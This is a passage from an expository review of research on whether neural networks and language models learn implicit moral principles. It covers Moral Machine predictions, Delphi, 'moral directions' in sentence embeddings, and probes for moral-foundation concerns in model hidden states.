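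The result does show that the features gave the network no information it couldn't already derive, but it doesn't show how the network derives it. The game has 18 human characters and 2 animals, so there are 36 possible human-animal pairings. The network might have a single inner state that responds to all of them, or it might have learned a separate correction for each. Either would make the extra input redundant, but only the single state would meet Evans's requirement that one cause explain all the verdicts a principle covers. If the network learned separate corrections, the principle would match its predictions but play no part in producing them.

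The accuracies are also weaker evidence about the network than they look, because they measure agreement with the players. Two predictors that are right about 77.4% and 77.1% of choices would disagree with each other 45.5% of the time if they were never wrong about the same choice. The true figure must be far lower here, since much of the error comes from players who disagree with one another about the same dilemma. But only a direct comparison with the network can show whether a list of principles restates what it learned.

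### Scientific regret minimisation

The follow-up study, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), makes that comparison. It argues that with a large dataset, researchers should correct a simple model where it disagrees with a good network, not where it disagrees with the raw data. The paper calls this scientific regret minimisation because it focuses on avoidable errors.

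Let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would save the left side in dilemma $x$, $g(x)$ the choice model's prediction, and $y$ the recorded result, which differs from $f(x)$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. On average,

$$E\big[(y - g)^2\big] = E\big[(f - g)^2\big] + \sigma^2.$$

The noise inflates the gap between the model and the data, and the biggest gaps in a large dataset may be mostly noise. The network's predictions contain errors too, but these shrink as the training set grows. Once these errors distort the comparison by less than $\sigma^2$, comparing the model with the network is more reliable than comparing it with the data.

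According to the raw data for one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 players let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. The network predicted 16.8%, which was almost certainly closer to the truth, because the figure in 44 similar dilemmas was between 11.3% and 25.5%. A researcher who worked from the raw data would have tried to explain a preference for pets that most players don't have.

Agrawal and colleagues made four rounds of corrections using a larger set of 15.2 million choices, and tested the models on dilemmas outside the training set. The choice model began with 22 weights and an accuracy of 75.6%. Adding the six contrasts raised its accuracy to 76.0%, and adding finer ones, such as doctors against other people, raised it to 76.4%. Combining the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's position eventually brought it to 76.8%, the same as the network's. A table that records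 the majority's choice in every dilemma scores 80.4%.

A short list comes within 1.2 percentage points of the network, but the list that matches it has 211 weights. That is far fewer than the network's 3,000 or more, though still too many for anyone to use as premises. Even after four rounds, the choice model and the network still differed by as much as 28 percentage points, down from about 43 at the start. Smolensky would expect some errors to remain. A generalist can answer that a weak contributory standard doesn't have to specify amounts, so most of the 211 weights needn't be part of any principle.

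Reading principles off the final weights is difficult. A dog has a weight of 0.333, almost the same as a man's 0.339 and higher than an old man's 0.271. The model still favours humans over animals, mainly through a separate weight of 1.034 on the contrast between them. Apart from rounding, that weight equals the weight for a car heading towards the humans (0.828) minus the weight for a car heading towards the animals (−0.207). The same relationship holds for all 21 contrasts in the model. One would expect this if any two of the three features determine the third. Many different sets of weights would then give exactly the same predictions, so accuracy could not show which set was right.

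The length of a restatement also depends on its vocabulary. "Humans against animals" is a simple idea in English, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that, in terms of the network's inputs, each of the six contrasts is at least as complex as a combination of 20 characters. They also ran an automatic search that started from combinations of two or three inputs and ended with 181 features and an accuracy of only 75.8%. People who already had the right concepts found a better list by looking at the errors.

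The principle of saving humans before animals turned out to need an exception for criminals. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by asking new participants to choose between saving a dog and saving a person. Depending on the circumstances, participants saved a criminal 63% to 78% of the time, and a homeless man, an old man or another man 79% to 91% of the time. The exception therefore reflects how people choose and isn't a quirk of one network or dataset. A network can learn this exception from verdicts even though few of the people who gave them would state it as a principle.

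### Delphi

The Moral Machine network can only judge dilemmas built from a fixed cast of characters, whereas Delphi accepts any short description in English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained Delphi in the journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion weights, already trained on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments, mostly by American crowdworkers, which they assembled from four existing datasets. Delphi returns a class (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "It's rude".

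On examples that weren't in its training set, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models, matched them 79.5% of the time without being given any examples. When Delphi was trained on only 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,700, it still scored 86.9%. This suggests that most of the distinctions it uses came from its earlier training, and that it mainly learned from the verdicts which ones to apply.

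Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 compound situations, which add details to a simple action. Delphi's answer to mowing the lawn late at night is "It's okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere, but "It's rude" if your neighbours are in town. Whenever a detail shifted people's judgment of the simple action, Delphi's judgment shifted in the same direction. The size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases.

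One would expect perfect agreement on direction from a network with contributory standards, but a particularist would also expect it from a good judge. The test compares Delphi with people one situation at a time, so it doesn't check whether a detail such as noise at night always counts the same way. In the lawn example, the noise seems to count only if somebody can hear it, which would make the presence of neighbours an enabler. To establish that, one would have to vary the neighbours and the noise separately across many activities.

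### Where Delphi breaks its own patterns

The preprint *Can machines learn morality?* already acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent. Delphi's developers also found that it struggled with unlawful acts. They thought being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*.

For the journal version, Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for one kind of inconsistency, using statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". A network that applied the principle "everyone has these rights" would agree with every statement. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often those about poor people and other groups of low social standing. It disagreed with only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so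 some of the original disagreements may have been about what rights people have in practice. But Delphi still disagreed more often about a few groups, such as homeless people, than about others.

The journal version also describes a hybrid system that adds explicit rules to Delphi, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The hybrid splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgment on each part along with the verdicts that follow from the rules, and searches for the overall answer that leaves the fewest conflicts. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on extreme cases that members of the public had used to get wrong answers from Delphi, and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

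If Delphi's judgments had already followed Gert's rules wherever they apply, adding the rules should have made little difference. The gain suggests that Delphi didn't follow them reliably in cases unlike its training data. The loss on ordinary cases is harder to interpret, because crowdworkers may not follow the rules exactly either, or the system may have misapplied them.

### Giving Delphi a morality questionnaire

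Three researchers at Canada's National Research Council gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use on people, to try to find out which principles it had learned. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* starts from a version of the pattern argument: if Delphi can judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles.

They used three questionnaires. The first has 44 questions about whether an action's rightness depends on autonomy (individual rights), community or divinity (purity and religious authority). The second measures the importance of five "moral foundations", which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The third has nine statements about two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good. The two parts are impartial beneficence, which gives everyone's welfare equal value, and instrumental harm, which allows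 harm for a greater good.

People answer these questionnaires on a scale, but Delphi can only agree, disagree or return a neutral answer. The researchers therefore turned each item of the first questionnaire into ten differently worded prompts and gave 1 point for agreement, 0.5 for a neutral answer and 0 for disagreement. Delphi agreed with every concrete moral statement in the second questionnaire, so to tell the foundations apart, the researchers had to test whether it also rejected milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history".

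Delphi's verdicts gave the most weight to autonomy, followed by divinity and then community. Among the moral foundations, they gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to loyalty. They agreed with every scenario based on impartial beneficence and with none based on instrumental harm.

The researchers had predicted that Delphi would reflect the views of the people who labelled its data. The labellers whose backgrounds are known were mostly young, white and college-educated, and other surveys suggest that crowdworkers on the same platform lean liberal. Earlier research had found that younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy, that liberals give most weight to care and fairness, and that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to accept impartial beneficence. Delphi's answers fit all three findings. However, nobody gave the questionnaires to the labellers themselves, so the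 comparison shows only that Delphi's broad rankings match what is typical of these groups.

The researchers then tested Delphi on short stories about particular cases, where its verdicts often departed from the principles it had seemed to endorse.

| Stories | Verdict that the questionnaires suggest | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one person, not five | wrong | acceptable |
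| Pushing a man in front of it to save five | wrong | wrong |
| Eight other sacrifices of one person for the rest | wrong | wrong in all eight |
| Five harmless but disgusting acts, such as a family eating its dead dog | acceptable | wrong in all five |

Delphi also gave negative verdicts on 11 of 16 acts that were merely odd, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. This supports Talat and colleagues' criticism that its training data mix morality with other norms.

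Some of Delphi's answers conflicted even within a single questionnaire. It disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, but it also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. It scored 10 out of 10 on the idea that following scripture can never be wrong, but only 3.5 on the same idea about religious tradition.

These conflicts reveal a weakness in the method. Most items in the first questionnaire ask about general principles, so the scores measure Delphi's agreement with stated principles. A network can easily agree with a sentence about harm even if its verdicts on harmful acts have some other basis. The stories are better evidence of implicit principles, but there were few of them. The researchers also had access only to the public website, which its developers had already updated to block racist and sexist answers, so some results may reflect those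 updates.

### Choices that fit stable preferences

A network could have principles that no questionnaire mentions. Economists have a test that doesn't require naming any principle in advance. It checks only whether a set of choices could come from stable preferences. Suppose someone picks tea when coffee is available, coffee when juice is available, and juice when tea is available. Unless the person likes all three equally, no fixed ranking can explain these choices.

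In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applied this test to 39 language models in October 2024. The models rated five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After one round of answering freely, each model completed 160 rounds in which it had to choose from a menu of 100 ready-made sets of answers. A formula restricted each menu so that a model usually couldn't give its favourite answer to every statement. The menus overlapped, so choices in different rounds could contradict each other.

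Seror then scored how consistent each model's choices were and compared the scores with those of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random sets. About two would be expected to do so by chance, so there is some real consistency in the group, but it is hard to be sure about any one model. The consistency was also far from perfect, with the lowest score among the seven at 0.333 on a scale where 1 means no contradictions. Seror warns that the restricted menus probably lowered the scores, since a model's preferred answer was often missing.

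Failing the test isn't good evidence that a model lacks moral preferences. Several models picked the first option on every menu, and one model's output described its selection as random. Comparing 100 lists of five numbers is an odd way to express a moral view, and most of these models are now well out of date.

Passing isn't good evidence of a moral principle either. A model that always chose the list with the most 2s and 3s, regardless of the statements, would be highly consistent. Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal answers all lie between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. One small model had answered 0 to every question in the free round, yet its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8. Running the same menus with five statements about food would help show whether the preferences concern morality or just numbers. Rewording the statements, which Seror leaves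 to future research, would be another useful check.

### How far behaviour can go

A single contrary verdict refutes a total standard. Contributory standards are harder to refute, but a researcher could test them on the Moral Machine network, as on Guarini's, by comparing pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. Reversing the crossing signal in millions of dilemmas would show whether crossing illegally ever makes the network more likely to save a group. The test needs no new data from players because the network returns a prediction for any dilemma.

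Retraining a network can provide some behavioural evidence about its inner states. Evans expected tacit knowledge to show in how people learn and forget. One could train the Moral Machine network a little further on dilemmas in which a cat takes priority over a woman, then check its predictions for a choice between a man and a dog. The two dilemmas use different character inputs, so a change that carries over from one to the other must pass through weights they share. If all 36 pairings of a human with an animal changed together, and choices between two humans stayed the same, the network would probably have a single state behind its preference for humans.

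The same experiment would be less informative with Delphi. A language model already represents "man" and "woman" as similar words, so a change could spread from one to the other even if the model had learned no principle about humans. For such models, researchers have to examine the hidden states.

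## The "moral direction" in language model embeddings

In 2019, two years before Delphi, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt looked for moral verdicts in language models that had not been trained on them. Its method used sentence embeddings to place any action on a single line from "don't" to "do". These are early results from models that were tiny by today's standards.

### Scoring an action by its answers

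Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, assumed that the embedding of a question lies closer to a fitting answer than to an unfitting one. They computed embeddings for "Should I murder people?", "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". They then compared the question with each answer by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With $q$ for the question, $a$ for the "yes" answer and $b$ for the "no" answer, the score is

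$$\text{score} = \cos(a, q) - \cos(b, q).$$

If the similarities were 0.5 and 0.7, the score would be −0.2, which leans towards "don't". The wording of a question affects the score, so they averaged over ten questions, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?".

To test the score, the researchers needed verbs that were clearly "Dos" or "Don'ts". They took lists of pleasant words, such as "rainbow" and "vacation", and unpleasant words, such as "cancer" and "poverty", from psychology experiments. From about 20,000 verbs, they picked the 50 whose embeddings were most strongly associated with the pleasant words and the 50 most strongly associated with the unpleasant ones. The "Dos" include "brunch" and "sightsee", and the "Don'ts" include "murder" and "torture" but also "rot" and "suppurate".

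A verb's association with pleasant words correlated with its question-and-answer score at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This shows only that the score tracks pleasantness, though Jentzsch and colleagues took it as a sign that text contains an imprint of people's moral choices. Leaving out all the verbs in the middle also probably made the correlation look stronger.

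Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *The Moral Choice Machine*, then scored short phrases. Many of the rankings were sensible, such as greeting a friend above greeting an enemy and helping coworkers above helping a thief, but others were bizarre. "Torture prisoners" got the same score as "talk to my husband" (0.003), and "eat animal products" (−0.061) scored lower than "kill people" (−0.047). They conclude that the method can rank variations on one action but that its rankings of unrelated actions are questionable.

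The same researchers retrained the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, on texts from different periods to trace how morals had changed. When it was trained on books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" ranked third among the phrases. When it was trained on religious texts and national constitutions, "travel to Germany" ranked second, although "travel" and "Germany" never occur close together in those texts. Some of the apparent changes in morals are therefore probably noise.

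### From answers to a direction

The next version of the method dropped the answers and used an idea from earlier research on gender bias, which had found a direction in word embeddings that separates male from female words. The group published preliminary results in a 2019 preprint, *BERT has a Moral Compass*. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues gave the full account in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022.

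The method starts from 64 verbs. Many, such as "cuddle" and "slaughter", come from the earlier lists of "Dos" and "Don'ts", and the researchers added more neutral ones, such as "go" and "eat". They put each verb into the ten questions and averaged the ten resulting embeddings. The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a version of Google's language model BERT trained further to produce more useful embeddings of whole sentences.

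They then applied principal component analysis, which Guarini also used on his network. The first component is the direction in which the 64 averaged embeddings differ most, and the researchers called it the moral direction, $m$. To score a new action with embedding $u$, they projected it onto that direction:

$$\text{score}(u) = u \cdot m = \sum_k u_k\, m_k.$$

Finally, they divided every score by the largest one in size, which belonged to "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1.

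As a made-up example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the verbs are "thank" at (4, 3), "kill" at (−4, −3), "walk" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "drive" at (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0, 0), and they differ most along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which accounts for 96% of the variance. "Thank" scores 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, "kill" scores −5, and the other two score 0. Now suppose "return a lost wallet" lies at (1, 2). It scores 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2, or 0.4 after dividing by 5. If "joke with a friend" lies at (2.5, 0), it also scores 0.4, because the projection discards the difference between the two positions.

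The example also shows that the first component depends heavily on the choice of verbs. With only "walk" and "drive", it would be the direction between those two, and "thank" and "kill" would both score 0. Principal component analysis uses no labels, but choosing verbs from opposite extremes provides much of the information that labels would.

Schramowski and colleagues tested this by replacing their verbs with random samples from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The resulting scores had correlations of 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01 with people's moral ratings, compared with 0.78 for the chosen verbs. So the difference between good and bad is prominent enough in these embeddings that ordinary verbs sometimes reveal it, but not reliably. When the researchers instead used a new set of "Dos" and "Don'ts" that shared no verbs with the original, the new first component had a correlation of 0.92 with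 the old one.

### Agreement with people

The moral direction accounted for 25.64% of the variance among the verbs, which the paper wrongly calls the majority. The first component from random verbs accounted for about 15%. The two components after the moral direction had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.03 and −0.01), so whatever moral information the main components hold seems to be concentrated in the first. The encoder from the earlier papers had no such clear direction, and its first two components accounted for 12.11% and 7.86%.

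The researchers asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries to answer yes or no to 117 questions, such as "Should I kill time?" They converted the share of yes answers to each question into a rating from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes). The correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online participants, so a straight line through the scores accounts for about 60% of the variation in the ratings. The table gives some individual actions.

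| Action | Model's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction also did fairly well on 966 pairs of statements that differ in a few words or an added justification. One pair contrasts shooting a gun at a paper target with shooting at a person standing 100 feet away. The direction ranked the more acceptable statement higher in 84.16% of the pairs, although the researchers hadn't trained it on such pairs.

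### What context does to the score

"Kill time" and "kill people" became the standard example of the method's sensitivity to context. They share a verb but get very different scores, so the scores don't come just from looking up "kill" in a list of bad words.

BERT could still be scoring phrases by adding up the scores of their words. With the older encoder, "kill time", "steal time" and "waste time" were among the 25 highest-scoring phrases. "Time" apparently raised the score of the verb before it, which would give the right result for "kill time" even if the encoder had no representation of the idiom. BERT may do better because its hidden state for "kill" depends on the surrounding words. One could check this by comparing its scores for "steal" and "steal time".

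The gun phrases are a better test of whether the model has learned a moral consideration. If self-defence counts in favour of an action, mentioning it should raise the score. It raised people's ratings, from −0.9 to −0.7 among the students and from −0.4 to 0.0 online, but lowered the model's score from −0.4 to −0.7, possibly because "defend" tends to occur in texts about violence. Similarly, the model scored "helping old people" lower than "helping". Two phrases can't establish how the model treats self-defence or old age in general, but they show that a high overall correlation is compatible with errors about the features that a moral principle would mention.

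### Filtering toxic text

Schramowski and colleagues also used BERT's moral direction to make GPT-2's output less offensive. GPT-2 writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely candidates. At each step, the researchers added each candidate to the text so far, scored the result with the moral direction, and removed candidates that scored below a threshold. They always kept at least five so that GPT-2 could continue.

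They tested the filter on 100,000 sentence openings and generated several continuations of each. Perspective, a commercial tool, rated how toxic the continuations were. For toxic openings, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 71% of the time without the filter and 31% of the time with the filter's threshold set to 0. For non-toxic openings, the share fell from 29% to 7%. Another method, which trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, reduced the shares to 58% and 22%.

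These are good results for a filter built from 64 verbs. They are weaker evidence about morality, because Perspective defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. A filter that detected only an unpleasant tone might do equally well. With a strict threshold of 0.5, the text became noticeably more cheerful. For example, GPT-2 completed "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with "angel in my life".

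The experiment also doesn't show whether BERT uses the direction for anything, since the filter only removes words from GPT-2's list based on BERT's embeddings.

### Moral verdict or pleasant tone

The direction could be a measure of sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. This is a serious possibility because many of the method's 64 verbs came from lists that Jentzsch and colleagues had built from pleasant and unpleasant words. Pleasant actions such as smiling and cuddling are seldom duties. In most of the 117 questions, the pleasant actions are also the permissible ones, so a sentiment score alone could match people's answers fairly well.

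The 2020 paper contains a simple test of the older question-and-answer score, in which the researchers added pleasant adjectives to a harmful action.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.0261 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.0213 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.0191 |

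Harming good and friendly people is surely no better than harming people in general, yet the phrase with seven such adjectives scored higher than "killing time" (0.009). The encoder's design helps explain this, because it begins by averaging the word embeddings. Each pleasant word therefore pulls the average towards the pleasant side, whatever its role in the sentence.

This is strong evidence that tone distorted the older score. BERT doesn't average words in this way, so its moral direction may not be distorted as easily. However, later tests found that it too relied heavily on individual words.

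### Five languages

In 2023, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues applied the method to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They used one model for each language and the multilingual model XLM-R, and machine-translated the verbs and questions.

Their first attempt mostly failed. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, without the extra training that Sentence-BERT gets. For XLM-R, the correlation with the online participants' ratings was between −0.30 and 0.10, depending on the language. They then trained the models further on pairs of sentences labeled by their logical relationship, and the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86. For most of these models, pretraining alone didn't produce a moral direction that this method could find. The extra training might have created part of it,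 for instance by separating sentences that contradict each other. A few models did well without the extra training, including the Chinese one, which had a correlation of 0.70.

Single-language models for different languages also gave similar scores to the same actions, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. Some of this agreement may arise because the questions and much of the extra training data were translated from English. The ratings don't show whether each model fits the culture of its language's speakers, because nobody in an Arabic-speaking country or the Czech Republic took part in the online study.

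Hämmerl and colleagues looked for cultural differences in film subtitles, where the same line exists in two languages. For each comparison, they read the 500 pairs of lines whose scores differed most and found mainly mistakes. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It scored "Ich erwürg dich" ("I'll strangle you") at 0.90. In English, both XLM-R and the single-language model gave "Traitors ... like you!" a positive score, perhaps because of the words "like you". Since these are the worst cases from a large collection, they show what causes the largest differences between languages, but not how often such errors occur.

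Hämmerl and colleagues then used the models to score the statements in a questionnaire on the five moral foundations, and compared the results with surveys from China, the Czech Republic, Germany and the United States. No model reproduced the average pattern of human answers, and the differences between models didn't match the differences between countries. The surveys are an imperfect standard, because most respondents were university-educated and, in the three Western countries, individuals varied more than national averages did. Even so, a difference between two models' scores isn't good evidence of a cultural difference.

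*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) found that older GPT models matched survey results much less closely when the prompt used the wording "People in [country] believe".

### Negation

Negation is a basic test for any moral classifier, because "you should lie" and "you should not lie" give opposite advice in almost the same words. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged in both 2020 and 2021 that their models sometimes handled negation badly. Hämmerl and colleagues had to work around the problem in their questionnaire by removing "not" or "never" from two statements and reversing the sign of the resulting scores. They also reworded other statements in which a strongly negative word dominated the score, such as those that condemn a bad action.

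A person who disapproves of cruelty should agree with the sentence "cruelty is wrong", but a score that follows the word "cruelty" will be negative for both the cruel act and the sentence condemning it. This failure suggests that the score often reflects what a sentence mentions rather than what it asserts.

### What a single direction could show

Even a direction without these faults would only rank actions. A model that ranks walking above killing may have learned a standard against killing, but it may just place killing near assault and poisoning, or respond to how unpleasant the word sounds.

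A fixed direction doesn't imply fixed principles either. The embedding $u$ depends on all the words together, so the same feature can raise the score in one case and lower it in another. Finding a contributory standard would take the same kind of paired cases as in Guarini's network, but the tone would also have to be kept constant, which makes the cases harder to construct.

A single score also can't show why an action is wrong. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) criticises the method for this reason and reports that sentence embeddings had to be trained on human labels to distinguish moral values such as fairness and loyalty. Larger language models may need less of this supervision, since Yu and colleagues found distinct directions for different moral concerns in models that had only been pretrained.

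### Later findings

Researchers have since found similar directions in newer models, usually by subtracting average hidden states instead of using principal component analysis. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compared 48 sentences about good actions with 48 about bad ones. The resulting directions matched human ratings of other actions, so the basic finding doesn't depend on BERT. But the paper reports that some models mix up moral value with other kinds of value, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

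*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found a sentiment direction in Llama 3 8B without using any sentiment labels. This direction ranked a positive sentence above a negative one about 77% of the time. A moral direction that predicts moral ratings no better than the sentiment direction would add nothing beyond sentiment. The most useful cases for comparing the two are unpleasant duties, such as reporting a friend's crime, and pleasant wrongs, such as enjoying a holiday paid for with stolen money.

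Tone affects the answers of newer models too. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added a positive or negative emotion to descriptions of moral situations without changing the action. Seven models judged the action more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The added emotions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, but more capable models were less susceptible, so the problem may be much smaller in today's best models.

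Even with the influence of tone removed, the direction might not be specifically moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* computed a direction from unacceptable to acceptable in 14 models, and in all of them moral judgments shared it with other kinds of judgment. But models also represent more than acceptability. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) found two directions at right angles in each of three models, one for whether the verdict is favourable and another for whether the reasoning appeals to rules or to consequences.

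## Whether language models separate different kinds of moral concern

To follow several contributory standards, a model needs more than a single scale from bad to good. If harm counts against an action and keeping a promise counts in its favour, the model has to distinguish the two before it can weigh them. Researchers have looked for such distinctions in language models' hidden states, mostly using a list of moral concerns from psychology.

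### Moral Foundations Theory

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, holds that people's moral judgments draw on a few innate concerns. The first five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity), which one of Delphi's questionnaires covered. Liberty was added later. Each concern has an opposite, such as harm for care and cheating for fairness. Park (2023), in *Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning*, recounts Haidt's comparison with taste, in which people share the same few taste receptors although their cuisines differ.

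The theory also predicts that the concerns fall into two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue instead that moral judgments are largely judgments about perceived harm. Yu and colleagues point out that the two clusters don't appear reliably in surveys outside Western countries, so a model that fails to reproduce them may still resemble some people.

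### Six directions in one model

Reblitz-Richardson looked for the six concerns in OLMo-2 1B using 40 pairs of sentences per concern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs, matching each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. At each of the model's 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per concern on 32 pairs and tested it on the other 8. For every concern, a probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but with only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

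The angles between the probes' six directions are more informative. The average cosine at layer 7 was 0.26, so the directions are mostly separate but share a component. Cosines close to 1 would mean the model had a single detector for moral content of any kind, while cosines close to 0 would mean the concerns had nothing in common.

Any probe that separates loaded text from neutral text might find such a component. To check, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for non-moral properties (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), and their average cosine was only 0.013. The average rose to 0.53 when all six shared one set of neutral sentences, but pairing each sentence with its own neutral counterpart removes this effect.

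The shared component could still be emotion. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, but sentiment was the only emotional property among the six non-moral ones, so the sentiment probe had no other emotional probe to resemble. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a set of emotional but non-moral concepts as the missing control and leaves it to future work.

The paper also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", the number of principal components needed to cover 90% of their variance. This is weak evidence of separate concerns, because five is the most that six directions can have once the analysis subtracts their average, and six random directions also score five. The result shows only that the six directions don't collapse onto one or two dimensions.

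### How far to trust the directions

Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but is trained on only 64 sentences, so many directions would separate those sentences perfectly. In two dimensions, for example, if a moral sentence is at (1, 1) and a neutral one is at (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify the sentences correctly, even though the two directions are at right angles. An accurate probe's direction, and every angle measured from it, can therefore depend on which sentences happened to be in the training sample.

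Reblitz-Richardson checked for this by drawing 200 random samples of 32 pairs from the original 32, with some pairs repeated and others left out, and retraining the probe on each sample. A direction counted as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. Nearly all the directions in layers 6 to 15 met this threshold, with averages between 0.80 and 0.85, while most of those in the earliest layers fell just short.

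This is a weaker check than it seems, because each new sample shares about 20 of its pairs with the original. Suppose the 32 pairs differed in completely unrelated ways, and one found the direction by subtracting averages. The expected cosine would still be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{63}} \approx 0.71.$$

Trained probes needn't match this figure exactly, but it makes 0.8 a low threshold. The directions classify new sentences well, so they contain real information, but they are probably also quite noisy.

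Noise makes the concerns look more separate than they are. If each measured direction has a cosine of $r$ with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors are unrelated, then the measured cosine between two concerns is about $r^2$ times the true one. With $r = 0.7$, a measured cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.53. The contrast with the non-moral probes still holds, because they had equally small samples.

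As a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B, using 30 short scenarios written by psychologists, five for each concern. For each concern, the cosine between the original and new directions was between 0.07 (authority) and 0.21 (liberty). That is well above the cosines for random directions, but below the average of about 0.4 between *different* concerns within the original set. Part of the gap arises because shared neutral sentences raise the cosines within a set, and because five scenarios give a noisy average. Even so, the directions seem to depend heavily on who wrote the sentences.

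### Control tasks

A probe's score can also reflect the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the hidden states of an older language model called ELMo. In the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

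$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe with a hidden layer could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Barez and colleagues still describe the method as a standard baseline in their 2026 survey.

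Other researchers have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the control task for every word in the training set, so the task is rather trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

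The method needs adapting for moral sentences. If a researcher gave each sentence a random label, a probe would score about 50% on new sentences however flexible it was, because no test sentence occurs in the training set. The researcher would have to assign the random labels to something that recurs across sentences, such as the main verb.

In a related check, Reblitz-Richardson applied the probes to OLMo-2 1B at different points in training. They averaged 51% accuracy at the start, when the model's weights were random, 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000, so they were detecting something the model had learned. That may be mainly vocabulary, though, because in the fully trained model every probe already got at least 15 of the 16 test sentences right at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words.

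### Which concerns lie close together

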